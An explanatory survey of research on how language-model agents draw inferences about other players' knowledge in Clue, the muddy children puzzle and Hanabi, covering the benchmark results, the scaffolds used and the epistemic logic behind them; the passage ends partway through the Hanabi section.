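In Group Binary Search, an agent never sees another player's number, and repeating its own number after a wrong total is often sensible. In the code game, by contrast, B hears that A's guess of 4 is wrong, so repeating it would waste a turn. Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how often language models repeat another player's rejected answer in a game like this.

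Game software often prevents agents from repeating a rejected guess, which makes it hard to measure how often they would. In *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, Parikh and Ghosal (2026) had three GPT-4o agents play a word game called Connections. One agent picks a secret word and reveals its first letter. A second thinks of any word starting with that letter and gives a clue to it, hoping that the third agent will guess the word and the first won't. If the first agent names the word, that word is blocked. The software lists the blocked words in the prompt and makes an agent try again if it uses one anyway. Parikh and Ghosal report the numbers of wrong guesses and blocked clues but not of these retries, which would have directly shown how often agents repeated blocked words. In a variant where the first agent could change its secret word during the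 game, they found that the model could not reliably recall what had happened so far.

Researchers use the word "scaffold" for software that stores, computes or restates information for a model. *Mastering Da Vinci Code* (2025) describes another scaffold, for a game in which players guess the numbers on an opponent's hidden tiles. The prompt lists, next to each tile, the numbers that the agent itself has wrongly guessed for it.

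The closest available count of repeated guesses comes from a single-player word-guessing game. *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics* (2024) reports that, over ten five-letter words, GPT-3.5 repeated an earlier guess five times, Gemini three times and Mistral twice, while Gemini Advanced never did. These models are long out of date, and they were repeating their own guesses, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current model would repeat someone else's.

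## Clue: cards shown and players who pass

In Group Binary Search, every player gets the same feedback. In the board game Clue (Cluedo outside North America), part of the answer to a question is public and part is private, so two players can watch the same turn and learn different things.

The game has 21 cards: six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms. One card of each kind goes into an envelope, and the players share out the rest. The envelope can hold any of 6 × 6 × 9 = 324 combinations, and the first player to name the right one wins.

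To gather evidence, a player suggests a suspect, a weapon and a room. Under Hasbro's official rules (2023), the player to the left must secretly show the suggester one of those three cards if they have any. If they have several, they choose which to show. A player who has none passes, and the next player has to answer. Once someone shows a card, nobody else answers. A player can also make an accusation and check it against the envelope. A player whose accusation is wrong takes no more turns but still has to show cards.

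### The private and public parts of an answer

Suppose D suggests Scarlet, Rope and Hall, and C shows D a card. Only C and D know which card it was. Everyone else learns only that C holds at least one of the three. If another player passed before C answered, everyone also knows that this player holds none of them. Players who sit after C never had to answer, so the others learn nothing about their cards. An agent that treated their silence as a pass could wrongly conclude that they hold none of the three.

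*Knowledge Games* (2000), a thesis on the logic of such games, gives a formula for showing a card. In its example, player 1 holds a red card, player 2 a white one and player 3 a blue one. Player 1 shows the red card to player 2:

L<sub>123</sub>(!L<sub>12</sub> ?r<sub>1</sub> ∪ L<sub>12</sub> ?w<sub>1</sub> ∪ L<sub>12</sub> ?b<sub>1</sub>)

Here L means that the numbered players learn something, ?r<sub>1</sub> means that player 1 holds red, ∪ means "or", and the exclamation mark indicates what actually happened. All three players learn that players 1 and 2 now both know player 1's card, but player 3 does not learn which card it is.

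A failed accusation reveals much less. The accuser puts the cards back without showing anyone, so the other players can rule out only that exact combination of three cards, two of which may still be right.

Shown cards and passes also give opposite kinds of evidence. A shown card cannot be in the envelope, while a pass makes it more likely that the named cards are there, and enough passes can prove it. In a puzzle from *Cluedo* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2015), Alice, one of six players, suggests Miss Scarlett with a knife in the kitchen, nobody shows her a card, and the reader is asked who committed the murder.

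Alice knows more than the others here, because she knows which of the three cards she holds. If she holds none, she has found the solution. The others know only that each card is either in her hand or in the envelope. But if Alice then does not accuse when she can, they can infer that she probably holds at least one of the three, assuming she would have accused if she knew the answer.

### Combining a card shown with a pass

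Return to D's suggestion of Scarlet, Rope and Hall. B holds Rope but sits after C, so B does not have to answer. A few turns later, someone suggests Scarlet, Knife and Kitchen, and C passes. B can now work out one of C's cards:

| What B knows | Could C hold Scarlet? | Could C hold Rope? | Could C hold Hall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B holds Rope | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| C showed D a card | Scarlet, Hall or both | No | Scarlet, Hall or both |
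| C passed on Scarlet, Knife and Kitchen | No | No | Yes |

D knows that C has the Hall card because D saw it. B didn't see it but can still be certain that C has it, and so that the murder happened in another room. A player who doesn't hold Rope, and knows nothing else about where it is, can conclude only that C holds Rope or Hall.

B needed both of C's answers. An agent has to remember "Scarlet or Hall" for several turns, recognise that the pass is relevant to it, and combine both with its own hand. A full game requires dozens of these steps, and one mistake can cause errors in later ones.

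### Eighteen games with two small models

In *How Clued up are LLMs?*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) built a text version of Clue without the board or dice. Six agents played, each with three cards. On each turn, an agent first wrote down what it could deduce, then made a suggestion or an accusation. If nobody had made an accusation after 30 rounds, the agents still playing had to make a final one.

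In the first six games, three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents made a fully correct accusation in four of these games, three times with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini. On average, the agents' accusations got 1.08 of the three cards right. An agent that held one card of each kind and guessed at random among the rest would average 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.525.

Gemini won on its first turn. With six players, it had seen at most five suggestions by then, so unless one of them had gone unanswered, it had little evidence and was probably lucky.

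The researchers then fine-tuned both models, training them further on 50 logic puzzles written for schoolchildren, with step-by-step solutions. Afterwards, Gemini scored 82% and GPT-4o-mini scored 87% on ten puzzles held back from training. In each of 12 further games, each model had one fine-tuned agent and two ordinary ones. No agent in these games identified all three cards, so first place usually went to whoever got the most right.

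| Agent | Agents per game | First places | Cards right in accusation (of 3) | Correct deductions per game | Wrong deductions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.88 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini made more deductions than any other agent, but its accusations were the least accurate, barely better than random guesses. Fine-tuned Gemini made fewer deductions and improved slightly on the ordinary version. Training on puzzles changed how many deductions both models made, but wrong deductions remained about the same share of the total.

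The ordinary agents also did worse in these games than in the first six. If a correct accusation had been equally likely in each of the 18 games, the chance that all four correct accusations would fall in the first six would be about 1 in 200. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that the fine-tuned agents changed the information available to everyone, but the experiment does not show how.

### How one wrong deduction can spoil a game

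Two or three wrong deductions matter even alongside ten correct ones. Under the prompt, each agent lists only the cards it thinks other players hold, not who holds them, so a listed card can be wrong only if it is in the envelope or the agent's own hand. The envelope holds three cards. If the researchers counted each card once, an agent with 2.7 wrong deductions had probably ruled out most of the solution.

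The software could then make the mistake permanent. The prompt lists the unknown cards, leaving out any card the agent has already deduced. If an agent wrongly decided that another player held Rope, the list on its next turn would omit Rope, even if Rope was the murder weapon.

This might explain some odd remarks from Gemini. In the games that the researchers read closely, every Gemini agent reported contradictions, and one wrote that "the entire game state is impossible". The GPT-4o-mini agents never did. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that Gemini's concern with contradictions may have hurt its play. But if an agent's own errors had gone into its record, the record really could be contradictory, and Gemini would have been right to say so. It would then have needed a way to find and remove the error.

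The agents may also have had trouble using passes. The history records who made each suggestion, which cards it named and who disproved it. To find out who passed, an agent has to use the seating order to work out who had to answer before the player who showed a card. The deduction rules in the paper's simplified prompt explain how to use disproofs and unanswered suggestions, but they don't mention individual passes. So if an agent in B's position failed to conclude that C held Hall, the prompt might be part of the reason.

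### A table that does the deduction

In a follow-up from September 2026, the researchers gave some agents a scaffold called a possibility matrix, which keeps track of where each card could still be. It is easiest to picture as a grid with a row for every card and a column for every place it could be, which in a six-player game means six hands and the envelope. The rules of Clue determine what has to happen to such a grid after each event:

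- When a player passes, all three named cards come off that player's column.
- When a player shows a card that the agent can't see, nothing comes off yet. The grid has to keep the condition that this player holds at least one of the three. If later evidence rules out two of them, the player must hold the third.
- When nobody answers a suggestion, the three cards come off the column of every player except the suggester. Each card must be in the suggester's hand or in the envelope, and the suggester knows which.

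Two further facts help to fill in the grid. Each player holds exactly three cards, so once an agent has identified all three, it can clear the rest of that column. The envelope holds exactly one card of each kind, so if five suspects are in players' hands, the sixth is guilty. (Logicians describe this kind of reasoning as eliminating possible worlds, which the muddy children puzzle illustrates.)

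The follow-up used the same two models, again with three agents of each. In six games nobody had the matrix, in six everyone had it, and in six only some agents did. In their accusations, agents correctly named an average of 0.81 of the three cards without the matrix and about 2.9 when everyone had it.

The agents with the matrix won despite identifying fewer cards than the unaided agents. Their games lasted at most 11 rounds, and by the end they had identified about 14 of the 18 cards outside the envelope. The unaided agents played for up to 20 rounds and came close to identifying all 18, but still accused wrongly. An agent that really knew where all 18 were would only have to name the other three.

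The way the researchers counted known cards may partly explain this. The first study counted an agent's own cards, cards that others had shown it and its correct deductions, but did not subtract wrong deductions. If the follow-up counted the same way, an agent could know all 18 cards by this measure and still believe that two of the envelope cards were in other players' hands, which would be an observation-belief gap.

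With the matrix, Gemini made almost no wrong deductions, and all its accusations were correct. GPT-4o-mini kept making wrong deductions at about the same rate, but its accusations also became nearly perfect. It seems to have taken the answer from the matrix without getting better at deduction.

These results show how much a program can help an agent that reasons badly, but not whether the agent could reason well with better notes. Some Hanabi experiments have the same problem because they supply deductions to the model. The matrix also replaced a long history with a short record, and Şenol's experiments suggest that this alone can help a lot. The researchers propose comparing the matrix with written summaries and with tables that the models fill in themselves. It would also be useful to test a table that lists every pass and disproof but contains no conclusions drawn from them.

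### Knowing the answer and waiting

The matrix also sent an agent a signal when only one suspect, one weapon and one room remained. In the games where everyone had the matrix, 33 of the 36 agents received this signal before the game ended, so they had the solution and only needed to make an accusation.

Many agents waited to make an accusation after receiving the signal. The game went on for an average of 11.1 more turns when a GPT-4o-mini agent received it and 8.2 when a Gemini agent did. With six players, each gets a turn at least once every six turns, so an agent that accused at its first opportunity would have ended the game sooner. In the mixed games, the average waits were 18.0 and 15.3 turns.

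The researchers also recorded when an agent first suggested the exact solution and nobody could disprove it. The agent held none of the three cards, since all of them were in the envelope, so it had enough evidence to be certain. In the 12 games with a matrix, the winning accusation always came at least seven turns later, so that agent never won on its next turn. It eventually won only two of the six games where everyone had the matrix and three of the six mixed games, and another player won the rest.

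This is a belief-action gap, at least for the agents with the signal. The prompt told them to use the matrix but did not require them to accuse when the signal appeared. Waiting can be justified while the answer is uncertain, because a player who accuses wrongly can no longer win, but once the answer is known, waiting only gives the other players time to catch up.

The delay also affects what others can infer. In the puzzle about Alice, the other players take her failure to accuse as a sign that she holds one of the cards she named. If Alice were one of these agents, she might hold none of them and be delaying her accusation.

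### Why the unaided agents improved too

In the mixed games, the agents without the matrix averaged 2.71 correct cards, compared with 0.81 when no agent had it. Their prompt was the same in both conditions.

The researchers propose that agents with the matrix made more informative suggestions, which gave everyone better evidence. This can't fully explain the result if the unaided agents still had to piece that evidence together themselves. In the mixed games, the unaided agents identified only about 14 or 15 cards, fewer than in the games where nobody had the matrix. They made similar numbers of correct and wrong deductions in both kinds of game. It is unclear why agents that had failed to use nearly complete evidence would do so well with less.

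Some of the evidence may have needed hardly any deduction. In every mixed game, somebody suggested the exact solution, nobody disproved it, and the game continued for another 7 to 31 turns. An unaided agent could have repeated that suggestion as its accusation. In the first study, the software listed unanswered suggestions separately for the agents. Copying one is risky, because the suggester may have named a card from their own hand, as some agents in that study did deliberately. But it would work well if the agents with the matrix mostly named cards they did not hold. Comparing the unaided agents' accusations with earlier unanswered suggestions would show how often they repeated one.

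The scoring could also explain part of the improvement. A correct accusation ends the game, so only one agent per game can make one during normal play. If the average covers only accusations made during play, it leaves out agents that would have guessed wrongly later but didn't get the chance because another agent won first. In a game that runs to the round limit, by contrast, uncertain agents can be forced to accuse. The unaided average could then rise without any agent reasoning better.

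The researchers might instead have asked the losing agents for their answers after the game, in which case it matters whether those agents could see the winning accusation. The first study gives some evidence that losing agents could not see it. It reports a score for every agent, and in its first six games only the four winners had perfect scores. This evidence applies to the follow-up only if the follow-up collected its scores in the same way.

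GPT-4o-mini agents, some with the matrix and some without, won all six mixed games. Gemini won none, even though its accusations had all been correct when everyone had the matrix. The researchers think willingness to accuse may have mattered more here than having the matrix. It is still unclear how much of the 2.71 came from better evidence, copying or the scoring.

### What newer models might do

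Six games per condition are too few to separate small effects from luck, although the difference between 0.81 and 2.9 is too large to dismiss. Both models are also small and much weaker than the current best. The follow-up's researchers say that testing larger reasoning models might show whether the matrix mainly makes up for the weaknesses of small ones.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these Clue experiments with current models. The nearest recent evidence is from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), in which newer models played many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game where a good team tries to identify a hidden evil team. Patel describes agents pooling their information to expose the evil team's schemes, but also sees limits in their long-term strategy and reasoning. Players in that game can lie about what they know, whereas a Clue player who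 holds any of the named cards has to show one, so a model that does well at one game may not do well at the other.

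## The muddy children puzzle: learning from "I don't know"

In the muddy children puzzle, players reveal information by saying they don't know the answer, just as a Clue player reveals which cards they lack by passing.

Anne, Bob and Cath have been playing outside. Anne and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Cath doesn't, but each child can see only the other two foreheads. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. The children answer at the same time in each round. They are honest and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge. In the first round, all three say "I don't know". In the second, Anne and Bob say that they know.

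*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces the puzzle to an 1823 footnote about a French party game, in which two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and pinch other people's faces. Each victim laughs, thinking the joke is on the other one. A version with three philosophers appeared in a puzzle book in 1942, and from about 1980 logicians used the puzzle to develop formal theories of knowledge.

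### Counting the possible worlds

Each child is either muddy (M) or clean (C), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Logicians call each combination a possible world. If we list the children in the order Anne, Bob, Cath, the real world is MMC.

The father's statement rules out CCC, which leaves seven worlds. In the first round, a child who saw two clean faces would know they were the muddy one. Nobody knows, so there can't be exactly one muddy child, which rules out MCC, CMC and CCM.

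Anne sees that Bob is muddy and Cath is clean. That fits both MMC and CMC, but the first round has ruled out CMC, so Anne knows that she is muddy. Bob knows that he is muddy by the same reasoning. Cath sees two muddy faces, which fits both MMC and MMM, so she still doesn't know. When she hears Anne and Bob say that they know, she learns that she is clean, because in MMM nobody would know yet.

| What happens | Worlds ruled out | Worlds left |
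|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 8 |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | CCC | 7 |
| All three say "I don't know" | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Anne and Bob say they know, and Cath says she doesn't | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 |

In general, if *m* children are muddy, they all find out in round *m*, and the clean children find out one round later.

The children have to answer at the same moment because what an answer reveals depends on what the speaker had already heard. If Anne spoke first, Bob would know that he was muddy as soon as he heard her "I don't know", because if he were clean, she would have seen two clean faces and known that she was muddy.

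### What a child misses by ignoring the first round

Suppose Anne ignores the first round. She can't choose between MMC and CMC, so she says "I don't know" again in the second. If she started out thinking all the worlds equally likely, she gives herself a 1/2 chance of being muddy, even though what has been said makes it certain. This is an observation-belief gap, and better memory wouldn't necessarily close it, because Anne could remember everything the others said and still not work out what it implied about her own forehead.

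Her mistake also confuses Cath, who hears Bob say that he knows and Anne say that she doesn't. If everyone reasons correctly, that can't happen in either of the worlds Cath still considers possible, because Anne and Bob would both know in MMC and neither would know in MMM. Cath can tell that something has gone wrong, but not necessarily who made the mistake.

Van Ditmarsch also describes a case with no such warning. Only Anne is muddy, but she wrongly fails to speak up in the first round. Bob and Cath each see one muddy face, and each concludes from Anne's silence that they must be the second muddy child. Their reasoning is correct, but Anne's mistake leads them to a false conclusion. An agent should therefore treat a partner's "I don't know" as proof only if it has good reason to think that the partner would have worked out the answer.

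### The logic of public announcements

Public announcement logic turns this reasoning into general rules. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (Eckhardt and Pym, 2024) sets out the standard version before developing its own. A model *M* consists of a set of worlds, a record of what is true in each, and, for each agent, links between the worlds that agent can't tell apart. For example, Anne has a link between MMC and CMC because they differ only in whether her own forehead is muddy.

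Agent *a* knows a statement φ, written K<sub>a</sub>φ, if φ is true in every world that *a* can't rule out. Before the first round, Anne doesn't know that she is muddy, because she can't rule out CMC, where she is clean.

A truthful public announcement of ψ deletes every world in which ψ is false. If *M*|ψ is the smaller model that remains, the rule for "after ψ is announced, φ holds" is

*M*, *w* ⊨ [ψ]φ if and only if *M*, *w* ⊨ ψ implies *M*|ψ, *w* ⊨ φ,

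where *w* is the world in question and ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true there. Let φ be the father's statement and ψ the statement that no child knows whether they are muddy. Then [φ][ψ](K<sub>Anne</sub> m<sub>Anne</sub> ∧ K<sub>Bob</sub> m<sub>Bob</sub>) is true in MMC. In words, after both announcements Anne and Bob know that they are muddy.

An announcement can become false as a result of being made. "Nobody knows whether they are muddy" is true when the children say it, but Anne and Bob know a moment later. In a paper on a related hat puzzle, van Ditmarsch (2025) gives the usual example, a sentence of the form "*p* is true and Anne doesn't know it". Telling Anne this makes the second half false, because she then knows *p*. An agent that treats everything it hears as permanently true will therefore make mistakes with statements about what others know.

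The logic can also express common knowledge. Cφ is true in a world if φ is true there and in every world you can reach by following any number of links, for any mix of agents. Each link adds one more layer of "everyone knows".

### Why the father has to say it aloud

All three children can see mud, but "at least one of us is muddy" is not common knowledge until the father says it. Anne can't rule out CMC, and in CMC Bob would see two clean faces and be unable to rule out CCC. So Anne knows that somebody is muddy, but she doesn't know whether Bob knows it. The statement is not common knowledge before the father speaks because these two links lead from the real world to one without any mud.

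Without his statement, the children could say "I don't know" forever and learn nothing. No child knows whether they are muddy in any of the original eight worlds, so the answer rules out none of them. According to Van Ditmarsch, such puzzles usually need an initial announcement to make the players' ignorance informative.

Telling each child privately may not be enough. In a variant that van Ditmarsch adapts from earlier work, the father promises each child an envelope with information about the mud, but doesn't say when it will arrive. Suppose all three envelopes arrive before the first round. In the second round, Anne worries that Bob hadn't received his when he said "I don't know", so she can't learn anything from his answer. Bob has the same worry about her, and neither ever steps forward.

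When software sends the same fact to several agents in separate messages, each agent may know the fact without knowing that the others know it too. Posting the fact in a channel that all the agents know they share is closer to the father's announcement in front of all the children.

### How far stated opinions should bring people together

The children only say whether they know something. People and agents more often state opinions, and two theorems describe what ideal reasoners would learn from those opinions.

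Robert Aumann proved the first result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, receive different private information and update by Bayes' rule. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

The proof uses the set of all worlds that can be reached from the real one by following either person's links. The first person's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals *p* whatever private information they might have received within this set. Averaging over those possibilities gives the event a probability of *p* in the whole set. The same argument for the second person gives *q*. Both numbers are the probability of the same event in the same set, and both people started with the same probabilities, so *p* = *q*.

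The theorem doesn't explain how opinions become common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed one way this can happen in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). They assumed that each person could have received only finitely many pieces of information, and that both know the possibilities. If the two take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each updates on what the other says, they will agree after finitely many announcements.

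For example, a referee draws a number from 1 to 9, each equally likely. Dan learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Eve learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. Each knows how the other's information works, and they want to find the probability that the number is 3 or 4. The number drawn is 1.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| Dan says 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where Dan would have said 0 | 1–6 |
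| Eve says 1/2 | 5 and 6, where Eve would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Dan says 1/3 again | 4, where Dan would now be certain | 1–3 |
| Eve says 1/3 | Nothing | 1–3 |

Dan's second announcement is the same as his first, but Eve learns from it. If she had treated his unchanged opinion as no news, she would have stayed at 1/2. The children's first "I don't know" is informative in the same way, although it also seems to add nothing.

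People can reach agreement and still know less than if they had shared their evidence. Suppose Dan sees one of two tossed coins, Eve sees the other, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each says the probability of a match is 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they had said what they saw, both would have known the answer.

The assumptions are also demanding. Real agents may start with different probabilities, update badly, say things they don't believe, or doubt that the other person is reasoning well. If two agents still disagree after a long exchange, at least one assumption has failed. But agreement doesn't prove that they reasoned well, since one agent may have copied the other.

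### Nine models and 1,400 puzzles

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave language models a version of the puzzle with ten children. The model plays one child. Its prompt gives a minimum number of muddy children, what the child can see and everyone's answers from earlier rounds. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether its own forehead is muddy.

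The researchers asked only about the round in which the child first has enough information to know, because in any other round the model could repeat the child's previous answer. "I don't know" is therefore never correct in this test.

The puzzles use seven stories. Three are well known and involve muddy children, wise men in coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes. The other four are new and involve gymnasts, patients, tenants and singers. Each story has 100 puzzles with full views, in which everyone sees everyone else, and 100 with partial views, in which a grid of zeros and ones shows who can see whom.

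Five of the nine models did no better than guessing on the ordinary muddy children puzzle with full views. GPT-4 and Mistral Small 24B each got 52% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 48%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and OLMo 3 7B each got 46%. Always answering "Yes" would have scored 55%.

Claude Opus 4.6's place in this group is surprising, because it is a strong model from 2026. It may have done poorly because the prompt required models to write the answer first and explain it afterwards. The four models that did well are all built to reason before they write an answer. Users can turn that reasoning on or off in Opus 4.6, so its score may reflect the settings more than the model's ability.

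For the other four models, the table gives macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for "Yes" and "No". Each F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Familiar story, full views | New story, full views | Familiar story, partial views | New story, partial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
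| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.986 | 0.942 | 0.279 | 0.084 |

All four were almost perfect with full views, even in new stories, but did far worse with partial views. Tossing a coin between "Yes" and "No" would score about 0.49 with partial views, so even the best results there look poor.

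However, these scores could reflect two very different kinds of failure. A model could score 0.61 by guessing slightly better than chance, or by answering 44% of the puzzles correctly and saying "I don't know" to the rest. In the second case, it would miss a lot of evidence but never draw a false conclusion. GPT-5-nano's 0.084 is so far below chance that it probably answered "I don't know" most of the time.

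### Pattern matching or a harder problem?

Gabay and colleagues think that the successful models mostly use "reduction", which means recognising a problem as a version of a familiar one and applying the known solution. If so, the models fail with partial views because those problems don't match a familiar puzzle. Alternatively, partial views may just make the problem harder.

The full-view results are weak evidence of careful reasoning, because a model could get a perfect score without considering any possible worlds. It would only have to answer "No" if anybody has already said that they know, and "Yes" otherwise. This rule works because the muddy children are always the first to know and all find out in the same round, so a child who can now work out the answer and has heard nobody else claim to know must be muddy.

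The rule fails when children can't see everyone else. In the paper's example, at least eight of the ten children are muddy, so at most two are clean. The model plays child 0, who sees five muddy children and one clean one, child 9, but can't see children 1, 6 and 8. In round 1, children 4 to 7 say they know whether they are muddy, and in round 2, children 2 and 3 say the same. The model must then work out whether child 0 is muddy.

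The correct answer is "Yes", although the simple rule gives "No". Children 4 to 7 knew at once because the grid lets them see their own foreheads, so their answers reveal nothing. The useful clue is that child 2, who can't see their own forehead, worked out the answer between rounds 1 and 2.

Child 2 could do that only by seeing a clean child. If child 2 had also been clean, another child would have seen two clean faces in round 1 and known that their own was muddy. The children who could see both said they didn't know, so child 2 had to be muddy. Child 2 can't see child 9 or child 0, so the clean child it saw must be someone else. That child and child 9 are both clean, and at most two children can be clean, so child 0 is muddy.

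This is much harder than the original puzzle because, with partial views, you have to keep track of who sees whom and work out why each child's answer changed. With full views, you only have to count muddy faces, because the children are interchangeable. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of worlds to consider, since ten children with at least eight muddy make only 56, whereas "at least one" makes 1,023.

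An earlier version of the study offers some support for both explanations. The researchers read 100 samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning for each of three kinds of puzzle. The model treated the problem as a variant of a known puzzle in 62% of samples for muddy children, 54% for gymnasts and 15% for gymnasts with partial views. Its accuracy on the three was 97.6%, 96.7% and 66.8%. This fits the idea that the model relied on familiar puzzles when it could. But with partial views it wrote about eliminating possible worlds, which is the right method, so it may have understood the problem and made mistakes in working it out. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

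The best evidence for pattern matching comes from comparing the stories. The printed examples for all seven stories use the same grid, so the logic seems to be the same throughout. Yet with partial views, GPT-5 scored 0.338 in familiar stories and 0.562 in new ones, and Gemini and Qwen also did better in the new ones. Harder computation can't explain that difference, but a well-known story may have led these models towards the well-known answer. GPT-5-nano, however, did better in the familiar stories. Pattern matching and harder computation probably both play a part, since partial views lowered every model's scores, even in stories that none of them would have recognised.

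Puzzles with partial views and only three or four children would help to separate the two explanations. They would need little computation, but the simple rule would still fail on them. If a model solved them, its difficulty with the ten-child puzzles would probably come from their length rather than from the idea.

Gabay and colleagues also made the test easier than a real game by putting the whole history into a single prompt. The model didn't have to notice each answer as it arrived or keep a record over many turns, and its own answer didn't affect anyone else. Agents in a live game would face these demands and could fail because of them. All nine models are now well behind the best available, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones.

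### Tracking a conversation with a program

A program can keep this kind of record for a model. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold that checks whether the conversation still supports what a language model is about to say.

One language model, the Interpreter, reads each utterance and labels it with one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates its records, which include a set of possible worlds, ranked by how plausible each agent finds them, and a map of which claims depend on which others. To check a new statement, the program finds the matching claim and uses the map to trace every claim it depends on. If any of these is no longer accepted, the program flags the statement.

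The researchers use the muddy children to illustrate the possible-worlds part, which goes from 8 worlds to 7, 4 and 1. (They print the children's first answers one after another, but the count of four is right only if the children speak at once.)

Their main experiments are about facts that change. In one benchmark, the model reads a long stream of facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced, and answers questions about the current ones. The comparison system searches the stream for the 50 most relevant facts, which can include outdated ones.

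| Model | One fact needed, search | One fact needed, verifier | Several linked facts, search | Several linked facts, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.3% | 97.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 97.8% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

The verifier made a small model almost as accurate as a much larger one. In a second benchmark, models had to judge a conclusion again after each of seven changes to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven judgments right in 34.8% of scenarios with the verifier and 24.2% with search.

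In these tests, the benchmarks gave the program the changes in a structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from ordinary text instead, results on the second benchmark changed by less than 2.3 percentage points. In long, open-ended conversations, the verifier scored 0.249 against 0.202 for search on questions that depended on something that had since been revised. When nothing relevant had changed, the two did about equally well.

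Losing track of revised facts is a different problem from failing to learn from "I don't know". The check uses recorded dependencies, not the possible worlds, so it could catch an agent that relied on a withdrawn claim, but it wouldn't show that Anne had missed an inference. The program would have to compare what she says with the remaining worlds to detect that.

That would be easy with three children, but each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of worlds. One of the researchers' examples, a conversation between engineers fixing a software failure, has 15 such facts, which allow up to 32,768 worlds. The Interpreter also has to recognise what each utterance does. The best one tested, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of the turns in that conversation, but only 30% of the time at the four turns where the engineers' understanding changed.

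## Hanabi: hints, plays and discards

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game used in SPIN-Bench, players see every hand but their own. The rules let them tell each other very little, so a good player has to learn from which hints a partner chooses to give.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build a pile in each colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

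- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points to every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next card for its pile, the team scores a point. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

A perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many researchers score it on the cards it had played by then. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to infer more from each hint than its literal content.

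### What one hint can reveal

Suppose Fay and Gil have played the red, yellow, green and blue 1s and nothing else. Gil knows from an earlier hint that his oldest card is white. He has just drawn his newest card and knows nothing about it. Fay now tells him, "Your newest card is a 1."

The hint's literal content is that this card is a 1, which isn't enough to make it safe to play, because only a white 1 would score. Eleven 1s are left, three white and two of each other colour, and Gil can't see any of them in Fay's hand or among the discards. On the literal content alone, the chance that his card is white is 3/11, or 27%.

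Gil can also infer from the hint that his other four cards are not 1s, because Fay had to point to every 1 in his hand. One of those four is his oldest card, which he knows is white. The white pile has to start with a 1, so he can't play that card yet and should keep it for later.

Finally, Gil can ask why Fay chose this hint now. She can see the card, and telling him about a useless 1 would usually waste a token. Suppose she would give this hint half the time if the card were white, but only one time in 20 if it were any other colour. Bayes' rule then gives

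(3/11 × 1/2) / (3/11 × 1/2 + 8/11 × 1/20) = 15/19,

or about 79%.

Plays and discards are evidence too. If Fay discards a card while the team still has hint tokens, Gil has some reason to think he holds nothing urgent. If she plays a card he has just hinted at, she probably understood the hint as he meant it.

### Conventions

Gil could be certain if he and Fay had agreed to point out a 1 only when it can be played. Hanabi players call this kind of shared understanding a "convention". Bard and colleagues note that a convention also gives meaning to a missing signal, because a partner who could have given the signal but didn't must be in some other situation.

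A well-known example is the "finesse". Kim, Lee and Mo take turns in that order. The red pile is empty, and the only 2 that anyone could play is the white one. Kim tells Mo, "This card is a 2." It is the red 2, but Mo will take it for the white 2 and try to play it. Lee foresees this mistake and wonders why Kim would cause it. The hint makes sense only if Lee holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and plays it before Mo's turn. Lee plays the red 1, Mo follows with the red 2, and the team scores two points from one hint token.

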